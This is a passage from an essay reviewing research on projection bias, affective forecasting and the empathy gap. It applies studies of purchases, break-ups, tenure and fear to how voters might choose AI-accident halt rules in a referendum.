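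These are mathematical results, so they show what would happen if people had this bias about fatigue. They could matter for the 90-day halt if living with it gets harder each week. Voters in the spring would then expect to be as patient in the twelfth week as in the first, and might choose too long a halt. The same voters could also make the opposite error and underestimate how badly they will want a halt on the night of the accident.

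### Coats, cars and smog

Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, looked for the bias in catalogue orders for cold-weather items. If customers project the desire for warmth they feel on a freezing day onto the future, they will order some things they later don't want. The researchers compared the temperature on the day of each order with whether the customer returned the item. They estimated that when the temperature was 30°F lower, the probability of a return was 3.95% higher. If this is a proportional increase, as the wording suggests, a return rate of 10% would rise only to about 10.4%.

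The returns make this better evidence than sales alone. People might have good reasons to order a coat on a cold day, such as finding a hole in the old one, but those reasons would not make them more likely to return the new one.

Cars cost far more than coats and last for years, so buyers have good reason to ignore the weather on the day. Yet Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, examined more than 40 million vehicle transactions and found that the weather at the time of purchase strongly affected whether people chose convertibles or four-wheel-drive vehicles. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance in a sample this large, and it is hard to dismiss as carelessness about small sums. But a sunny day is also better for testing a convertible with the roof down, so some buyers may have chosen one because they learned more about it on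 the test drive.

Of these purchases, insurance is the closest to an advance choice, since people pay now for cover in case they fall ill later. In *Something in the Air*, Chang, Huang and Wang (2018) studied sales of health insurance in China. When daily air pollution was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary fluctuation, people bought 7.2% more contracts. Buyers could cancel for free during a cooling-off period. If pollution during that period was one standard deviation lower than on the day of purchase, they were 4.0% more likely to cancel.

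The cancellations resemble the returned coats. Whether someone needs health insurance depends on years of exposure and on many other risks, so a few days of cleaner air should hardly matter. Chang and colleagues conclude that the pattern is inconsistent with rational choice theory and find the most support for projection bias and salience as explanations.

None of these percentages is an estimate of α, because the effect of temperature on returns depends on both the strength of the bias and how much the weather actually changes people's desire for a coat. A small effect could reflect a strong bias if that desire changes only slightly. Estimating α therefore requires further assumptions about the size of the change.

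### Rival explanations

Something is salient when it attracts attention. On a smoggy day, people think about the health risks of pollution and may give them more weight when deciding whether to buy insurance. When the air clears, their attention moves elsewhere and they cancel. Projection bias predicts the same purchases and cancellations, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart, even with data on both.

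One possible test is to look for people who hear about a danger without experiencing it. If people breathing clean air bought insurance after hearing news of smog in a distant city, that would point to salience or information rather than projection of a bodily state. CUHK Business School's *Does Air Pollution Prompt People to Purchase Insurance* provides some evidence of this. It reports research in which media coverage of pollution best explained when households bought insurance against critical illness. But news can also frighten people, and fear is a state they can project, so the test works better for smog than it would for AI accidents.

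Some evidence also counts against an explanation based on attention alone. Healthy people typically rate life with a serious illness as worse than patients do, and one common explanation is that they focus on the illness and forget the rest of the patient's life. But when Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson tried several ways to broaden healthy people's focus, the ratings of patients' quality of life went down. Encouraging healthy people to think about how patients adapt sometimes brought their ratings closer to the patients' own. These results support projection bias in medicine, though not necessarily in the sale of cars or insurance.

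Learning is another possible explanation. *Public Pollution Information and Private Health Insurance Purchase*, by Chen, Yuan and Zhang, uses the fact that China introduced real-time pollution monitoring at different times in different places. Once the readings were public, higher pollution made households significantly more likely to buy private health insurance. So some of the buyers in Chang and colleagues' study may have reacted sensibly to news about the air they breathe. Learning explains the cancellations less well, because people can learn very little from a few clean days about their exposure over the coming years.

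People may also mispredict the world rather than their own tastes. CUHK Business School illustrates projection bias with someone who sees heavy smog and wrongly assumes it will continue for much of their life, which economists would also call an extrapolative expectation. In the formula, this person is wrong about which s will occur, whereas Loewenstein and colleagues assume that people foresee s correctly but misjudge its effect on them. They say the distinction would make little difference to their model. It matters more for the referendum, because a public information campaign could correct a voter's false belief about the chance of an accident without helping them imagine their own fear.

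*Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor Movie Tickets* uses advance ticket sales for an outdoor cinema as a field test to separate these errors. Customers can look up a reliable forecast for the evening of the film, so they have little reason to treat the afternoon's sunshine as a prediction. If sales follow the current weather even when the forecast stays the same, extrapolation is a poor explanation, but projection bias and salience both remain possible.

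Attribution errors depend on a person's state during a past experience, whereas projection bias depends on their state now. Someone who enjoys a drink while very thirsty may not realize how much the thirst added to their enjoyment, and order the drink again when they are not thirsty. Kaufmann cites work by Haggag and colleagues that found this kind of error in two consumer decisions. After one AI accident, the public might similarly credit a halt with the relief they felt as their fear faded, and overvalue halts from then on. That would distort the next advance choice even if everyone made it calmly.

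Changes in wealth can help separate projection bias from present bias, according to Loewenstein and colleagues. People with projection bias who are getting richer will save less than they planned, because they did not expect to get used to spending more. People who are getting poorer will save more than they planned. Someone with present bias who does not realise it should undersave in both cases.

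A referendum provides little of the evidence needed for tests like these. Under the model, people choose consistently in any single decision, and their mistake shows up only when researchers observe them again in a different emotional or physical state. A single vote for a 90-day halt, held while voters are calm, could therefore come from voters with a strong bias, a weak one or none.

### What the formula leaves out

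Loewenstein and colleagues call their version "simple" projection bias and acknowledge that it is too restrictive as a general definition. It uses the same α for every state, which implies that a person predicts cocaine addiction as badly as thirst. It also uses the same α in both directions, although a frightened person might predict calm better than a calm person predicts fear. The mug prices and the snack bids in Fisher and Rangel's experiment suggest that the bias is about equal in both directions for mild desires, but there is no comparable evidence for fear of a disaster.

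The model also assumes that people are unaware of their bias. But many people know that they should not shop on an empty stomach, and Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that some personal rules exist to counter the bias. A voter who knows that calm people underestimate fear could support a stronger rule than she currently thinks she will want, but she would not know from this alone how much stronger to make it.

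People do not seem to gain that knowledge easily from experience. In another experiment by Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning, participants made offers for an object on behalf of buyers over five rounds, and learned after each round whether they had bid too high or too low. Their first bids were too low because they underestimated the owners' attachment to the object, but they improved with practice. When the experimenters switched to another object of similar value, the bids started too low again. The participants had learned what to bid for the first object, but not that owners become attached to what they own. A country that has lived through a pandemic may likewise have learned little about how it would react to an AI accident.

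The most serious difficulty is that citizens have rarely, if ever, been in the state they are voting about. The formula gives their true future preference a weight of 1 − α, which assumes they can at least partly predict it. That is reasonable for hunger, which adults have felt thousands of times, but it is less clear how people could even partly predict a preference that nobody around them has ever had.

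Loewenstein and colleagues cite figures on American high school students which suggest that unfamiliarity makes the error worse. Only 15% of occasional smokers thought they might be smoking in five years, but 42% were. Among students who smoked more than a pack a day, 68% expected to be smoking in five years, and 80% were still smoking at least half a pack a day. The occasional smokers, who knew less about addiction, made the larger error. As Loewenstein and colleagues point out, general overconfidence about self-control may explain part of the error, since even the heavy smokers were too optimistic.

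People who have no experience of a state may also get the direction of the change wrong. Loewenstein and colleagues give the possible example of noise, which people seem to expect to get used to but often find more irritating over time. People may also overestimate how much they will change. In the worked example, the formula allows the citizen to predict any figure from 2% to 10%, depending on α. If she imagines months of unbroken terror and predicts she will accept 15%, no value of α between 0 and 1 can describe her mistake.

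## Forecasting feelings: the impact bias and its critics

A voter who expects months of unbroken terror after an AI accident is making an affective forecast. If she is like the nurse, who had four bad days, her forecast shows the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strong a feeling will be or how long it will last. She could correctly predict her terror on the first night but wrongly expect it to last through the following month. Both sides in the main dispute over the impact bias accept that people may misjudge how long a feeling will last, but they disagree about whether people also misjudge its strength.

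Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, focused on how long feelings last and called the error the "durability bias". They thought people could often tell whether an event would feel good or bad, and roughly how intense the feeling would be. Most people know they would enjoy a weekend in Paris more than gallbladder surgery. But someone deciding whether to marry or divorce also needs to know how long the joy or misery will last, and Gilbert and colleagues suspected that people are much worse at predicting this.

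### Break-ups, tenure and a lost election

To find out, they compared people's predictions with reports from people who had been through the same event. In the first study, University of Texas students who had never had a romantic break-up predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and single students predicted how happy they would be six months into a relationship. In another study, assistant professors predicted their happiness after getting or failing to get tenure, a permanent post. In a third, voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for Texas governor predicted how they would feel a month after their candidate won or lost. Everyone rated their general happiness from 1 to 7.

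| Event | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Break-up within the past two months | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| New relationship, up to six months old | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| No tenure, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Own candidate lost, one month later | 4.07 | 5.33 |
| Own candidate won, one month later | 4.90 | 4.40 |

People overestimated how unhappy all three bad events would leave them. Students who had recently been through a break-up were about as happy as those who never had. Predictions for good events were much more accurate, although the professors expected tenure to make them happier than it did. The professors were also roughly right that the disappointment of missing tenure would have mostly faded after five years.

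Gilbert and colleagues point out a weakness in the break-up and tenure studies, which compare different people. Students who have never had a break-up may include those who would take it worst. The election study avoids this problem by following the same voters, but it is small, because the researchers reached only 25 of the original 57 by telephone. The tenure study is also small, with only seven people who had been denied tenure in the previous five years.

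### Focalism and immune neglect

Gilbert and colleagues list six possible causes of the impact bias, including mistaken beliefs about how events usually feel and a failure to imagine the event correctly. Barkan (2024), in *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting*, names focalism and immune neglect as the two main causes.

Focalism means thinking about the event and forgetting what else will be going on at the time. Gilbert and colleagues describe a mother imagining how she would feel seven years after the death of her youngest child. She is unlikely to consider her other child's part in the school play or an important new project at work, and it would seem perverse if she did. But such things would occupy her attention and affect her mood. Similarly, the nurse imagined the accident in the spring and left out her night shifts.

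Immune neglect means overlooking one's own ability to cope. People who receive bad news tend to make excuses, find fault with whoever delivered it, or decide that they never really wanted what they lost. Gilbert and colleagues call these habits the "psychological immune system". They work best when people don't notice them, because someone who catches herself inventing a consolation will probably stop believing it. This would explain why people leave them out of their forecasts.

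People don't need to recover from good news, so immune neglect should cause errors only about bad events. The pattern in the table fits this prediction, but Gilbert and colleagues mention that it may also have arisen because the bad events were worse than the good ones were good.

The election study contains a more direct sign of coping. As they left the polling station, supporters of Ann Richards rated how good a governor George Bush would be at 2.93 out of 7, and they expected their rating to stay the same if he won. A month after his victory, they rated him 3.60. He had not yet taken office, so his performance as governor could not have changed their minds.

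To separate immune neglect from other causes, Gilbert and colleagues staged disappointments that were either easy or hard to explain away. In one experiment, 91 female students applied for a $25 job by reading their answers to 15 questions into a microphone. The experimenters told half of them that a single business student would decide, using questions that had little to do with the job. They told the other half that three business students would hear answers to clearly relevant questions, and would reject an applicant only if all three independently agreed. The experimenters then rejected everyone.

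Some of the women had predicted that their happiness would fall by about 2 points on a ten-point scale, and be almost as low ten minutes later, whether they had one judge or three. It actually fell at first by 0.4 points in the group with one judge and 0.7 in the group with three. After ten minutes, the women with one judge were back to where they had started, while those with three were 1.3 points down. They had not foreseen that the unfair decision, made by one judge, would be easier to get over.

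This is good evidence that people overlook how they will cope, but it does not show that immune neglect caused most of the error. The women overestimated how unhappy they would be at the moment of rejection by well over a point, and by then they had not had much time to console themselves. The evidence for immune neglect is also not decisive. Direct comparisons between the groups supported it, but the broader test for an interaction between judges, timing and prediction was not statistically significant.

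A related experiment used a newspaper story about a baby who suffocated when a playpen collapsed. In one version the babysitter had forgotten to check the lock and left the baby alone for an hour while she watched soap operas. In the other she had done everything properly. Women who read only summaries expected their fear and worry to rise by more than 2 points on a nine-point scale in either case. Among women who read the full story, fear and worry rose by 0.1 points when the babysitter was to blame and 1.3 points when nobody was.

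Gilbert and colleagues suggest that blaming someone helps people keep believing that the world is fair and controllable. If so, the public might recover faster from an AI accident in which the developer was obviously careless than from one that nobody could have prevented. But the stories differed in other ways that could have affected how worried readers felt. The baby with the careless sitter had severe brain damage and only two or three years to live, and his family was poorer and lived in another state.

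### The dispute over the question

The Texas voters predicted how happy they would be in general a month after their candidate lost. When the researchers telephoned a month later, they asked about the voters' general happiness before mentioning the election. Levine, Lench and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that this procedure inflates the impact bias. People may misinterpret the prediction question as asking how they will feel about the loss. Someone who answers 4 might be right about that and still truthfully answer 5 a month later when thinking about her life as a whole.

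Levine and colleagues therefore expected people to predict their feelings about an event accurately. Patel and Urry (2024) report in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* that Levine's team found people's predictions relatively accurate when they later reported how they felt about the event, and less accurate when they reported how they felt in general.

Gilbert and colleagues anticipated this objection in 1998. They asked people to predict their general happiness, so anyone who forgot that other things would also be on their mind was making a real mistake, called focalism. They also designed their laboratory experiments so that people reported their feelings within minutes, when they could hardly have forgotten what had happened.

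The dispute is hard to settle because a voter who misreads the question will give the same answer as one who doesn't consider the rest of her life. The difference matters when people act on their forecasts. Suppose the nurse correctly predicts that thinking about the accident will still upset her after two months. If she then turns down a new job because she expects to be too upset to work, she is treating a forecast of how she will feel about the accident as a forecast of how she will feel in general.

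*Accuracy and Artifact* also included a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many earlier studies. Wilson and Gilbert criticised it in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They argued that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted their claim, classified studies badly, miscoded some of them, and merged experimental conditions that were meant to produce opposite effects. Merging such conditions could hide a real bias. If one group's instructions increase overestimation and another's remove it, the average is a poor measure of how people normally forecast.

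Levine and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern stayed the same after they made the exclusions and corrections that Wilson and Gilbert wanted. Lench and Levine later described their preliminary findings in a research proposal summarised on Grantome, a database of grants. People overestimated how often they would feel an emotion and how long it would last, but predicted its intensity far more accurately. Gilbert and colleagues had suspected something similar in 1998, when they wrote that people might judge intensity fairly well and duration badly.

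Some newer evidence suggests that people overestimate how intense their feelings will be even when the wording cannot explain it. In *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases*, Loisel-Fleuriot, Fovet and colleagues (2023) gave 30 adults short descriptions of 45 pleasant, unpleasant and neutral scenes. Participants predicted how each scene would make them feel, then watched 20-second films of the same scenes in a virtual reality headset. They found the pleasant scenes less pleasant, the unpleasant ones less unpleasant, and both less arousing than they had predicted.

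Participants gave each rating straight after the scene, so they had no time to be distracted by the rest of their lives. But when they made their predictions, they didn't know they would only see films. Someone who imagined a room full of spiders and then watched a video of such a room may have accurately predicted her reaction to real spiders.

### Absolute and relative accuracy

Forecasts can be wrong about the level of a feeling but right about how it compares with other feelings. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, give the example of someone who predicts a happiness of 80 out of 100 and reports 60. The forecast is 20 points too high in absolute terms. But if this person's happiness is usually 50, the forecast is accurate in relative terms because it correctly predicted a better day than usual.

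The same distinction applies to forecasts about several events. Suppose a voter predicts, on a scale from 0 to 100, how distressed she would be after each of three kinds of AI accident.

| Accident | Predicted distress | Actual distress |
|---|---|---|
| Systems fail for a day | 40 | 15 |
| People are injured | 70 | 45 |
| People die | 90 | 65 |

Every forecast is 25 points too high, so the order of the accidents and the differences between them are still correct. If the voter only has to say which accident should have the strongest response, the error doesn't affect her answer. But if she wants a halt whenever her distress would exceed 60, her forecasts will lead her to choose one after injuries, even though her actual distress would not exceed 60.

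Moeck and colleagues cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling, which found that people usually misjudged the level of their feelings but correctly predicted when they would feel more or less than usual. So researchers can reach opposite conclusions about how well people forecast their feelings, depending on which kind of accuracy they measure.

### Forecasts on ordinary days

Much of the research on affective forecasting concerns rare events such as elections. Moeck and colleagues studied how well people predict their feelings in daily life, and measured both kinds of accuracy. In their first study, 209 adults in Australia answered questions on their phones for a week. Nine times a day they rated how peaceful, relaxed, excited, enthusiastic, sad, dull, anxious and irritated they felt, each from 0 to 100. Every evening they looked back on the day and predicted their feelings for the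 next one. Before the week began, they had also predicted their feelings for the whole week.

The table shows the average error in points. A plus sign means that people expected more of the feeling than they reported.

| Forecast | Compared with ratings during the day | Compared with later recollection |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings tomorrow | +3.3 | +2.1 |
| Negative feelings tomorrow | +5.7 | −0.2 (not significant) |
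| Positive feelings next week | +3.3 | −2.2 (not significant) |
| Negative feelings next week | +16.0 | +8.1 |

The next-day errors are small for a 100-point scale. For the coming week, however, people predicted an average negative feeling of about 40 and reported about 24. Moeck and colleagues describe the errors in general as small, which is generous for a 16-point difference.

People's forecasts of their feelings were closer to what they later remembered feeling than to what they had reported at the time. Moeck and colleagues suggest that this is because both forecasts and recollections rely on memory, which is biased. If so, people would have trouble learning from their forecasting errors. A voter who expected to be miserable for a month may later remember the month as more miserable than it was, and conclude that her forecast was accurate.

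People also had some idea of which days would be worse than others. When they predicted 10 points more negative feeling than they usually did, they reported about 2.5 points more than usual the next day. Some of the shortfall may be due to the difficulty of measuring moods precisely.

The second study was about specific events. Each morning for two weeks, 69 people, a mix of local college students and Stanford alumni, wrote down what they were least looking forward to that day. They predicted how it would make them feel, on a scale from 1 to 5, and in the evening they reported how it had made them feel. They overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 points and underestimated their positive ones by 0.15. Both errors were small by the standard Moeck and colleagues had set before analysing the data, which was anything below 0.25 points.

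People overestimated boredom and anxiety by about twice as much as they overestimated negative feelings overall. They also overestimated anger and embarrassment, but their predictions of sadness and disgust were roughly accurate. As in the first study, they could tell which events would be worse than usual.

The study was fairly small, and each evening people had to say whether the event had gone as expected before they rated their feelings, which may have influenced their answers. Moeck and colleagues also removed 28 reports about events that had clearly not taken place. This was reasonable, since nobody can report their reaction to something that did not happen, but it means the results leave out the days people spent dreading something that never came.

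The two studies make it hard to believe that people are generally bad at predicting their feelings, but they are much weaker evidence about how people would forecast their reaction to a disaster. The unpleasant events were mild. On average, people rated their negative feelings at only 1.7, where 1 meant none at all. People also have plenty of experience with tedious meetings and awkward conversations, but hardly any with deadly AI accidents.

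Moeck and colleagues based their predictions for the second study on a theory by Buechel and colleagues that people are most likely to overestimate their feelings about an event when they expect it to have a large impact and it is very likely to happen and seems close. The spring voters were thinking about an event that would have a large impact but seemed unlikely and far away. According to this theory, they would be less prone to overestimate their fear than people awaiting an election result or a tenure decision, and might even underestimate it.

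### Which emotions people get wrong

Patel and Urry think some of the conflicting results may come from how researchers measure emotion. Some researchers treat emotions such as fear, anger and pride as separate. Others measure broader dimensions, such as how pleasant a feeling is and how aroused the person is. Many recent studies mix the two approaches by asking about separate emotions and then averaging the answers.

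One study they review asked people to predict how they would feel while running a race. The runners overestimated their nervousness and frustration and underestimated their confidence and pride. They were about right about how pleasant the race would be overall, so a researcher who asked only about pleasantness would have found little error.

Of the 21 results the review lists for negative feelings, 16 are overestimates, two are underestimates, one shows no significant error and two do not give a direction. For positive feelings, it lists six overestimates and six underestimates. The results therefore support an impact bias for unpleasant feelings much better than they support a general tendency to overestimate feelings.

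These counts are only a rough guide because Patel and Urry selected recent studies and did not attempt a complete review. They also did not test whether the method of measurement causes the differences, but they recommend that others do so. Researchers in this field have often looked for mistakes. About two-thirds of the articles in two earlier meta-analyses focused on inaccuracy, with words such as "error", "bias" or "failure" in their titles.

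Two of the reviewed cases involve serious danger. Danish soldiers about to deploy to Afghanistan expected more fear, anxiety and excitement than they later reported. People asked about catching COVID-19 overestimated how much fear, guilt and regret they would feel, although in one study they predicted their anger accurately. These cases are a better guide to how people would react to an AI accident than a dull meeting is, but most citizens lack the training and comrades that soldiers have.

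Patel and Urry also found few studies of quieter emotions such as calm and tiredness. This gap matters for the referendum because by the twelfth week of a halt, voters might be more tired than frightened.

### Sadness and death tolls

People also expect their feelings to reflect the size of a disaster. Nautilus' *The Death of Hundreds Is Just a Statistic* describes a 2008 experiment by the psychologists Elizabeth Dunn and Claire Ashton-James. Half of the participants read a short summary of a newspaper article about either five or 10,000 deaths, then predicted how sad the full article would make them on a scale from 1 to 9. Those who read about 10,000 deaths predicted more sadness than those who read about five. The other half read the full article and reported how they actually felt, and the larger death toll did not bring the expected increase in sadness.

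Focalism may be part of the reason. A summary offers little to think about besides the number of deaths, whereas a full article contains other details that can hold a reader's attention. Each participant also saw only one death toll. Someone who read about both disasters might well have found the larger one sadder, because the difference would have been obvious.

This result is a problem for anyone who expects public feeling to reflect how serious an accident is. Suppose the referendum had set a halt of 30 days for an accident that killed five people and a year for one that killed 10,000. Voters might support the longer halt because they expect the larger accident to upset them far more. If they then feel about equally sad in both cases, the year may seem too long or the 30 days too short.

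They could still think that 10,000 deaths justify a much longer halt. The experiment measured sadness, and people can care about numbers that do not move them. It also tested readers of a newspaper article, who had not lost anyone. A disaster that kills 10,000 people leaves far more bereaved families than one that kills five, so a country's total grief would be much greater even if each distant reader felt equally sad about both.

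### Weaker feelings, stronger effects

People seem to underestimate the power of future emotions in some cases and overestimate it in others. Smokers who have just had a cigarette underestimate how much a craving will change the payment they want for delaying the next one, while students overestimate how unhappy a break-up will make them.

Van Boven and colleagues think this contradiction is more apparent than real, because studies of the empathy gap measure attitudes, preferences and behaviour, while studies of the impact bias measure how people say they feel. In both cases, according to Van Boven and colleagues, people fail to anticipate how actively they will respond to an emotion. For example, they reinterpret bad news until it hurts less, and they try to satisfy a craving. People who overlook these responses overestimate how strongly they will feel and underestimate how much they will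 do.

The two responses can also work together. A person facing an embarrassing performance can make it less unpleasant by dismissing it as a silly experiment or by refusing to perform. Van Boven and colleagues suggest that the error that researchers find may depend on which response is easier. People can easily reinterpret hurtful feedback, but they find it easier to give in to a craving than to reinterpret it.

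This could explain the nurse's behaviour. Demanding a halt of several years may have been how she dealt with the fear, and may have helped it pass. In the spring she imagined being afraid but not what she would do about it, so she overestimated how long the fear would last and underestimated how long a halt she would want. Nobody has shown that supporting a policy relieves fear in this way, but the explanation fits the account by Van Boven and colleagues.

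The explanation must also account for cases in which people sometimes underestimate their feelings. Van Boven and colleagues describe people who had recently ended a relationship and underestimated how bad they would feel on Valentine's Day. In another study, people who had turned down a gamble underestimated how displeased they would be to learn that they would have won. In both cases, something drew their attention back to what they had lost or missed. Van Boven and colleagues therefore suggest that people also fail to foresee what they will pay attention to. People overestimate a feeling when daily life will distract them from its cause, and underestimate it when circumstances will keep reminding them.

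After an AI accident, most people would soon be busy with work and children, but funerals, a televised inquiry or a system still at large could keep the accident in their minds. An escaped system would also be hard to explain away, so people might recover from their fear more slowly than the students recovered from their break-ups. This makes the theory difficult to use in advance, because a forecaster has to predict the news as well as how people will cope.

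The two errors are also harder to tell apart than the difference in measurement suggests. Barkan had 120 students decide in advance whether they would take a second gamble if they lost the first. After losing, they were more willing to gamble than they had planned. Barkan calls this an impact bias, arguing that the loss felt less intense once they had experienced it. But one could equally call it an empathy gap, because the students had underestimated how much losing would change their choices. The experiment can't show which label is right because that depends on what the students felt, and it recorded only their choices.

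These findings still give the voter in the spring some guidance. She should expect to be less unhappy in general several months after an accident than she imagines, unless something is likely to keep reminding her of it. She can be more confident about which accidents would upset her most, unless they differ only in the number of deaths. She should expect her demands on the first night to differ from her present wishes more than now seems plausible, even if she is right that the fear will soon pass.

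## Predicting choices under fear, time pressure and loss

The voter can allow for the difference between her wishes in spring and her demands on the night of the accident only if she knows its direction, which depends on how the accident affects her. She will probably be frightened. She may also have to decide quickly, and the halt may threaten her job. Fear, time pressure and the threat of loss could each change her choices differently, and she may foresee some of the changes better than others.

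### The illusion of courage

Experimenters cannot put people in serious danger to see what they choose, so some of the most direct evidence comes from studies of a milder fear, looking foolish. In *Changing Places*, Van Boven and colleagues describe an experiment in which some participants had to decide whether to dance to Rick James's "Super Freak" in front of a large audience for $5. Others in the same room only imagined facing that choice. Everyone named the lowest payment they would accept to dance, and guessed what someone really facing the choice would answer.

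| Who answered, and about whom | Would dance for $5 | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| People imagining the choice, about themselves | 31% | $21 |
| People facing the choice, about themselves | 8% | $53 |
| People imagining the choice, about someone facing it | 36% | $13 |
| People facing the choice, about someone else facing it | 31% | $19 |

About four times as many people predicted they would dance as agreed to dance when the offer was real. Those who faced a real performance also said they had thought more about the audience and less about the money than those who only imagined it.

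People who faced the dance themselves were little better at predicting what others would do. They guessed that 31% would accept, probably because people tend to think that others are less easily embarrassed than themselves. A frightened official might likewise assume that her colleagues are calmer than she is.

Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2010), in *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions*, tested whether people overestimate their courage because they are calm when they predict it. They offered 61 students $2 to tell the class a funny story five days later. Of the 30 who decided in an ordinary mood, ten agreed. When they could decide again on the day, only four of the ten were still willing, and no one who had declined changed their mind. The other 31 students watched 82 seconds of the horror film *The Shining* before deciding. Two of them agreed, and neither went through with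 it.

The film seems to have given the students a better idea of how they would feel at the front of the class, even though it had nothing to do with telling stories. But so few students in the frightened group volunteered that they had little room to overestimate their courage. The students who had decided calmly were also more willing on the day itself. Van Boven and colleagues think that agreeing in advance made them somewhat more likely to perform, although the evidence comes from only four students.

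In a second experiment, 207 students either received or imagined an offer of $2 to dance alone to James Brown's "Sex Machine". Of those who imagined the offer, 33% thought they would accept, but only two of the 61 who received it did. The average price for dancing was $8.68 among those imagining it and $33.34 among those facing it. Two other groups watched a frightening or an infuriating film clip before imagining the offer. Only 12% of them thought they would dance, and their average price was $17.01. Strong emotion therefore made people's predictions more accurate, but they still underestimated how reluctant they would be to dance.

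Anger made people's predictions less bold about as much as fear did, which is surprising because other studies have linked anger to taking more risks. Van Boven and colleagues conclude that unpleasant emotions in general have this effect. But with only 46 people in each film group, they could easily have missed a modest difference between the two emotions.

They also tried the reverse at a gym, since exercise reduces anxiety. Half of the people who were about to exercise said they would dance for $5, compared with 79% of those who had just finished. Nobody received a real offer this time, so the experiment cannot show which group predicted more accurately, but the second experiment suggests that it was the people who had not yet exercised.

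To test whether a bad mood just makes people refuse everything, Van Boven and colleagues asked 82 students about dancing and about a dull job transcribing interviews, each for $5. Among those who had just watched the frightening clip, 12% were willing to dance, compared with 28% of the others. The clip made much less difference to transcribing, which 45% of those who had watched it and 50% of the others accepted. This supports their explanation, but the difference for dancing was just short of statistical significance.

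People can also underestimate their courage. In a 1980 study by Sherman, participants underestimated how willing they would be to sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone. Van Boven and colleagues suggest that singing to a stranger on the telephone is less embarrassing than performing for classmates, and that Sherman's participants were doing researchers a favour rather than earning money. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the fact. They also imply that the way a request is made can determine whether people overestimate or underestimate their courage.

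People who fear embarrassment may fail to step in during emergencies or to speak up against unpopular policies. Suppose the referendum made an official responsible for declaring when an AI system had escaped its developer's control. In the spring, she may be sure that she would make the declaration on good but incomplete evidence. On the night she has to decide, with the developer denying everything and reporters waiting, she could fear being publicly wrong far more than she expected.

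### Imagined and real unpleasantness

The people who imagined dancing knew that they would not have to do it, and they may have been careless with imaginary money. People usually say they would pay more for things than they actually pay. Kang and Camerer (2013), in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, used this tendency to test how well people imagine disgust. In a brain scanner, 27 people bid between $0 and $4 to avoid eating a few spoonfuls of each of 50 foods, including pigs' feet and canned oysters. They first made hypothetical bids, then real ones. At the end, a computer picked one food and a random price. Anyone who had bid less than that price had to eat the food, and everyone else paid the price to avoid it.

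When the choice is imaginary, people will bid too high if they underestimate how much they dislike spending money, and too low if they underestimate their disgust. If they make both errors, comparing their bids with real ones shows only which error is larger. The average bid was $1.63 when people imagined the choice and $1.92 when it was real, so calm people had underestimated their disgust by more than their dislike of spending.

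The foods that attracted high imaginary bids also attracted high real ones, with a correlation of 0.91. As with many forecasts of feelings, people got the order roughly right but the amounts wrong, though here they guessed too low rather than too high.

One weakness is that the imaginary bids always came first, so people may have raised their bids because they were seeing the foods again rather than because the choice had become real. Kang and Camerer reply that they found a difference between real and imaginary choices in an earlier study of desirable goods, whichever came first. This is reassuring, but that study did not test disgusting foods.

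The scans fit the explanation less well. In several brain regions involved in emotion and valuation, including the amygdala and the insula, activity tracked the size of the bids more closely when the choice was real. But the activity was strongest for the foods that people bid least to avoid. Kang and Camerer suggest that people still expected to eat these foods, since a high bid protected them from the worst ones. This is a reasonable guess about an unexpected result. If it is right, people were most aroused by the risk that remained after they had chosen.

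People may make the opposite error when somebody else will suffer. Kang and Camerer cite experiments by FeldmanHall and colleagues, in which people said they would give up more money to spare others mild electric shocks than they gave up when the shocks were real. This matters for the referendum because many voters would be paying for a halt that mainly protects strangers. The food experiment suggests that voters who feel threatened themselves will want to pay more than they expected. Voters who don't feel threatened may be less generous than they expected.

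### Fear and risk

Fear may also change how people feel about risk in general, including risks unrelated to what frightened them. Economists are interested in this because investors seem to avoid risk more after a crash, when they also have less money and may expect lower returns. To separate fear from these other changes, Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, recruited financial professionals at a trade fair. They showed half of them a made-up chart of a stock market boom and the other half one of a crash, and asked what they would do in that situation. Each participant then received 200 Swiss francs (about $220) and decided how much to put into a risky investment with known odds.

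Participants who had thought about a boom invested 58% of the money, compared with 45% for those who had thought about a crash. The crash group also reported more fear, and more fearful people invested less. When the odds were unknown, the crash group again invested less, although both groups had similar expectations of success. Experience in the markets did not seem to protect participants from the effect.

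In a second experiment, Cohn and colleagues aroused fear more directly. They warned participants that random electric shocks, either painful or too mild to hurt, would come during the next few investment decisions. People took fewer risks when they expected painful shocks, and the effect came from the expectation rather than the shocks themselves.

Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann, in *Countercyclical risk aversion*, could not replicate the result of the chart experiment with students. Neither the boom nor the crash affected how much the students invested. This might be because the charts had no systematic effect on their emotions. But the students' fear also varied for other reasons, and that variation was unrelated to how much they invested.

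Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *On the priming of risk preferences*, ran four online experiments with 1,939 people. The first closely followed Cohn and colleagues' original experiment and had about a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as theirs, but found none. The charts had not aroused much emotion, so the next three experiments used material designed to frighten people more. Thinking about a bad experience still did not reduce risk-taking, even when it changed how people felt. General mood had more to do with participants' choices than fear did. Whenever the material changed that mood, people who felt better took more risk.

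Alempaki and colleagues acknowledge that the original result may have been a fluke or an overestimate, or may apply only to professional investors. Their own participants could earn at most a few dollars from the investment, while the professionals dealt with much larger sums. But a sample of 1,939 members of the public is better evidence of how ordinary voters would react than a group of professional investors, and the results give little reason to think that merely reminding people of a disaster makes them avoid risk.

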